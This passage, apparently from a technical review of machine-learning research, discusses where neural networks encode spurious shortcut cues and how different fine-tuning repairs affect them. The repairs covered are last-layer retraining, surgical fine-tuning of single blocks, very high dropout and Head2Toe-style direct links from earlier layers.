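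These results don't fit a single short path from the cue to the label that bypasses most of the network. To tell a 3 from an 8, a network has to combine pixels into strokes and strokes into shapes. The path from an actor's name in GPT-2 could be shorter, because pretraining had probably already given the model features for the name. However, a narrow path through several blocks would also produce contributions from each of them. The experiment rules out a shortcut confined to one block, but it can't show how many paths there are within the blocks.

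The location also depends on the cue and the network's design. DeiT-Ti encoded the watermark mostly in blocks 2 and 3, but did 58.9% of its gender encoding in block 5, probably because gender is a more abstract feature than a digit. VGG-11, which has no skip connections, did 72.3% of its watermark encoding in block 4. The output layer's share of forgetting varied less, ranging from 67% to 88% across the four designs and three cues.

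Pretraining reduced the damage in most cases. The same watermark raised the error rate of ResNet-18, another image network, from 4.3% to 25.3% when the network was fine-tuned from pretrained weights, and from 7.0% to 48.4% when it was trained from random weights. This supports the earlier argument that a network is less likely to rely on a cue when it already has useful features from pretraining than when it still has to learn them.

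### How deeply fine-tuning changes a network

Before researchers could measure shortcuts block by block, they studied how much fine-tuning changes each layer. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the 12-layer version of BERT on MNLI, on finding the answer to a question in a passage, and on *dependency parsing*, which identifies the grammatical relations between words. For each layer, they computed how similar the vectors of thousands of tokens were to one another, then compared these similarities before and after fine-tuning.

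Fine-tuning on MNLI changed BERT the least. Even in the second-to-last layer, the pattern had a correlation of 0.84 with the original. Fine-tuning on question answering left the first seven layers nearly unchanged, while parsing altered the network from layer 4 or 5 onwards. Freezing experiments put the tasks in the same order. MNLI accuracy hardly fell unless Merchant and colleagues froze the last two layers. A BERT cut down to its first three layers did about as well on MNLI as the whole network, which suggests that most MNLI pairs need little processing. High MNLI accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model uses the deeper computations that HANS requires.

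In their argument about HANS, McCoy and colleagues inferred that BERT could tell subjects from objects, but the evidence came from BERT before fine-tuning. Merchant and colleagues trained probes on BERT after fine-tuning on MNLI. Probe scores fell by only 0.4 points from 92.9 for identifying who did what to whom, and by 0.5 points from 95.5 for grammatical relations. The largest drop across eight linguistic tests was 2.2 points. Most of the syntactic information was therefore still present in a model of the kind that fails on HANS, though a probe can't show whether the model used it. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, likewise found that fine-tuning largely preserves the spatial arrangement of BERT's representations.

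### Whether late change only reflects larger gradients

If fine-tuning mainly changes the layers near the output, the earlier layers may already compute what the task needs. The later layers may also change more because they receive larger gradients, an explanation Merchant and colleagues considered. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) tested the gradient explanation directly in 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

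Billa ran the same texts through each model before and after fine-tuning, rotated the two sets of activations into the best possible alignment so that rotation alone did not count as change, and measured the remaining difference at seven depths. A straight line fitted to the seven measurements had a positive slope, meaning that change tended to increase towards the output, in 189 of 190 runs with ordinary training methods.

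In the control runs, Billa rescaled every update so that each layer's weights $W$ moved by the same proportion:

$$\frac{\lVert\Delta W\rVert}{\lVert W\rVert}=0.001$$

If the weights of one layer have a total length of 50 and those of another have a length of 20, for example, they move by 0.05 and 0.02 at each step, however large their gradients are. The table shows the slopes when models continued with the kind of prediction they had learned in pretraining:

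| Model | Ordinary training | Equal steps |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| OPT, 125 million parameters | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Gradient size seems to explain the whole slope in the small Pythia model, part of it in CodeGen and almost none in the other three. In CodeGen and Pythia, the attention and MLP blocks of a layer take the same input in parallel, whereas in the others the MLP block runs after attention and uses its output. But this design difference can't fully explain why the models differ, since a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters had a slope of 0.27 with equal steps.

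The slope also vanished or reversed in all four GPT-style models when Billa trained them to give similar vectors to two versions of the same text. This is weaker evidence about gradients because the early layers receive almost no gradient in this task, so the rescaling may mostly have amplified noise.

Even if differences still grow with depth when every layer is changed by the same proportion, that doesn't prove that fine-tuning targets the late layers. A change in one layer alters the input to every later one, so differences can accumulate. Billa's experiments didn't include chatbot training or tasks with a planted cue, but they do show that researchers can't infer a thin late transformation, or a bypass, just from finding that the last layers changed most.

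### Retraining only the last layer

A better test of whether the earlier layers still supply the right features is to leave them unchanged and retrain the output layer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) took networks that had already learned a shortcut and replaced the output layer with one trained on a small balanced dataset, in which the shortcut cue did not predict the label.

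To measure reliance on the cue, they divided the test data into groups by label and cue, such as water birds on land, and reported accuracy for the worst group. The first two datasets below contain images and the other two contain text:

| Dataset and cue | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
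| Hair colour, gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MNLI, negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments, mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages fell because they weight each group by its share of the training data, where the cue usually helps.

Another experiment on the bird images gives more direct evidence that the right features survive fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a network on images in which the background always matched the bird, and its accuracy for the worst group was 38.4%. On test images with a plain grey background, the same network reached 94%, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced data. It could still recognise the birds, even though the fine-tuning data included no examples where the background was misleading. It probably gained much of this ability from pretraining on ImageNet.

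The network still processed the bird, but the background had more influence on its output. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's logits for a whole image were close to the sum of its logits for the bird alone and the background alone. Retraining the output layer changes how much the bird and the background each contribute.

Retraining the last layer has limits. In images that combined a handwritten digit with a car or truck, like those of Shah and colleagues, a new output layer could recover the vehicle with high accuracy if the digit predicted the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, but not if it always did. This network started from random weights, so it had no earlier ability to recognise vehicles. On MNLI, training the whole network to do well on its worst group reached 77.7%, 3 points more than retraining the last layer. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is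 Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that on medical data retraining the last layer can help the worst group but still leaves the network susceptible to spurious cues.

Retraining the last layer was also less effective against the preference of standard image networks for texture over shape. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the output layer of one such network on images without natural textures, which raised the share of conflicts between shape and texture decided by shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. When a whole network was trained on those images, the share was 81.4%. The remedy with randomised option names in Laya also depended on changes before the final scoring layers.

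### Choosing which layers to train

The output layer is the best place for a repair only when the problem lies in how the network uses its features. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, first trained image networks on one dataset, then adapted them to a different one using a small number of labelled examples. They compared training all weights with training one block and freezing the rest. The table gives accuracy on the new data for four of their seven main tests:

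| What changed in the new data | No adaptation | All weights | Best single block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, blur and similar corruption | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% (first) |
| Different kinds of object within each class | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% (middle) |
| Labels reversed, so that 0 became 9 and so on | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% (last) |
| Gender no longer predicted hair colour | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% (last) |

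Reversed labels are the clearest example of why it matters which layer is tuned. The network still recognises the objects, so the output layer alone can learn the new labels. For corrupted images, the first block can learn to undo the corruption so that the later blocks receive the kind of input they were trained on. If the corruption multiplies the input by an invertible matrix $A$ and the first layer multiplies its input by $B$, replacing $B$ with $BA^{-1}$ restores the original result exactly.

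Lee and colleagues checked this reasoning by adding noise to the weights of one block and then retraining different parts of the network. When the noise was in the first block, retraining that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for retraining all weights and 33.7% for retraining only the output layer. With a small dataset, retraining everything can damage layers that were already right. On corrupted images, the advantage of training one block shrank as the number of new examples grew.

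But a successful repair doesn't show where the shortcut formed. In the clearest case, Tsoy and Konstantinov found that the networks encoded gender mostly in block 5, yet the output layer is the best place to reduce its influence. Repairs elsewhere can increase errors. When the researchers kept block 5 of VGG-11 clean and trained the rest on skewed data, the error rate on hair colour rose from 21.3% to 32.5%. They suggest that the other blocks had to route the gender cue around the clean block and mixed it with the features for hair.

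Tsoy and Konstantinov's measures of encoding and forgetting helped predict which repairs would work. Together with a few details of each repair, such as whether it involved the first or last block, the measures explained 32–54% of the variation in how much it helped to freeze blocks or change a block's learning rate, but almost none of the variation for changes in the penalty on large weights. Tsoy and Konstantinov doubt that any general rule about which layers to train will work, because the measures differ so much between datasets and designs.

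Lee and colleagues had tried one such rule, which gives a layer a higher learning rate if its gradient is large relative to its weights. It matched or beat training all weights equally on all seven tests, but did worse than training only the best single block on six of them. Relative gradient size is thus some guide to where change is useful, but it can't replace testing each block.

### Very high dropout

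The repairs described so far require examples on which the cue fails. Another approach is meant to keep the network from relying on only a few features. *Dropout* sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step and scales up the rest to compensate. Zhang and Bottou (2024), in *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout*, applied it at a rate of 90% to the vector just before the output layer.

Dropout at a rate of 90% might help by reducing gradient starvation, in which a strong cue leaves little error to train other features. If a single unit carries the cue, dropout removes it in nine steps out of ten, and the error in those steps trains the other features. The network therefore keeps features that are redundant on the training data but might be useful elsewhere. If many units carry the cue, some will remain in almost every step, so dropout should help less.

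Zhang and Bottou tested the method on four image collections, each with four kinds of data, such as photographs, paintings and sketches of the same objects. They fine-tuned on three kinds and tested on the fourth. Average accuracy rose from 72.0% to 74.0% for the image network ResNet-50, compared with 72.9% for the best method that combined several checkpoints or models. For a larger image transformer, it rose from 70.5% to 71.4%. A more ordinary dropout rate of 50% produced about two thirds of the gain in ResNet-50.

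The gain depended on pretraining. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on less varied versions of the same images, very high dropout raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. When the network started from random weights, the best dropout rate was close to zero, and rates above 50% hurt performance. High dropout seems to help a network use features it already has but makes it hard to learn new ones. None of these experiments added a known shortcut cue to the data, so they show better OOD accuracy but not whether the network avoided a particular shortcut.

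Dropout can also slow learning. *ALLoRA* (2024) reports fine-tuning Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, with LoRA to classify people's occupations. High dropout prevented overfitting over ten passes through the data, but after a few passes, accuracy was lower than without dropout. A developer who fine-tunes briefly, as most do, could therefore lose accuracy on the main task.

### Short paths that help

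Some methods deliberately add short paths. *Head2Toe* (Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2022) left a pretrained image network unchanged and trained a new output layer that could read features directly from every layer. A feature from an early layer could then affect the answer without passing through the later layers. To avoid overfitting, the method kept only the features that were most useful for each task.

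Linking earlier layers directly to the output matched the average accuracy of fine-tuning all weights on 19 image tasks with 1,000 training examples each, using 0.6% of the training computation. It did better than fine-tuning on tasks that differed greatly from the ImageNet photographs used in pretraining, such as estimating distances in artificial scenes. The later layers may discard information that isn't needed to classify photographs, and a direct link would recover it.

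Evci and colleagues also tested whether the intermediate layers mattered or whether the output layer just benefited from more features. Adding features from the best intermediate layer for each task improved accuracy by 3.5% on average over using the last layer alone. Adding the same number of features from the end of a second pretrained network fell 1% short of that. The 3.5% is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the best layer using test results.

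Here, "out-of-distribution" means that the unfamiliar tasks differ from pretraining. The test images for each task still resembled its training images. The results therefore show that short paths can carry useful information to a new task, but not that the network would avoid relying on a cue that later became unreliable.

Their mathematical argument suggests that ordinary fine-tuning already does something similar. Let $w_{ij}$ be the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$, $h_i$ the activation of unit $i$, and $z_j$ the total input to unit $j$. If fine-tuning changes each weight by a small amount $\Delta w_{ij}$, the output $F$ changes by approximately

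$$\Delta F\approx\sum_i h_i\,c_i,\qquad c_i=\sum_j\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j}\,\Delta w_{ij}$$

The change in output is a weighted sum of activations from all layers, as if fine-tuning had added a direct link of strength $c_i$ from each unit to the output. Suppose a unit has an activation of 2, its weight to the next unit grows by 0.01, and the output rises 5 times as much as the next unit's input. The output then rises by $2\times0.01\times5=0.1$, as it would with a direct link of strength 0.05. The strengths can vary between inputs, so a fixed output layer only approximates this effect.

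Whether such a link generalises depends on what the unit represents. A link from a unit that responds to the shape of a duck's bill helps on any background, while an equally short link from a unit that responds to water fails when the duck is on land.

Language models can also do well when training repeatedly shortens the path through their layers. *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) describes models with more than a billion parameters that skipped randomly chosen layers during training, with maximum skipping rates of up to 99%. The models kept their accuracy and, for the same computation, had a lower prediction error than ordinary models through most of training. This agrees with Veit and colleagues' much older result for an image network.
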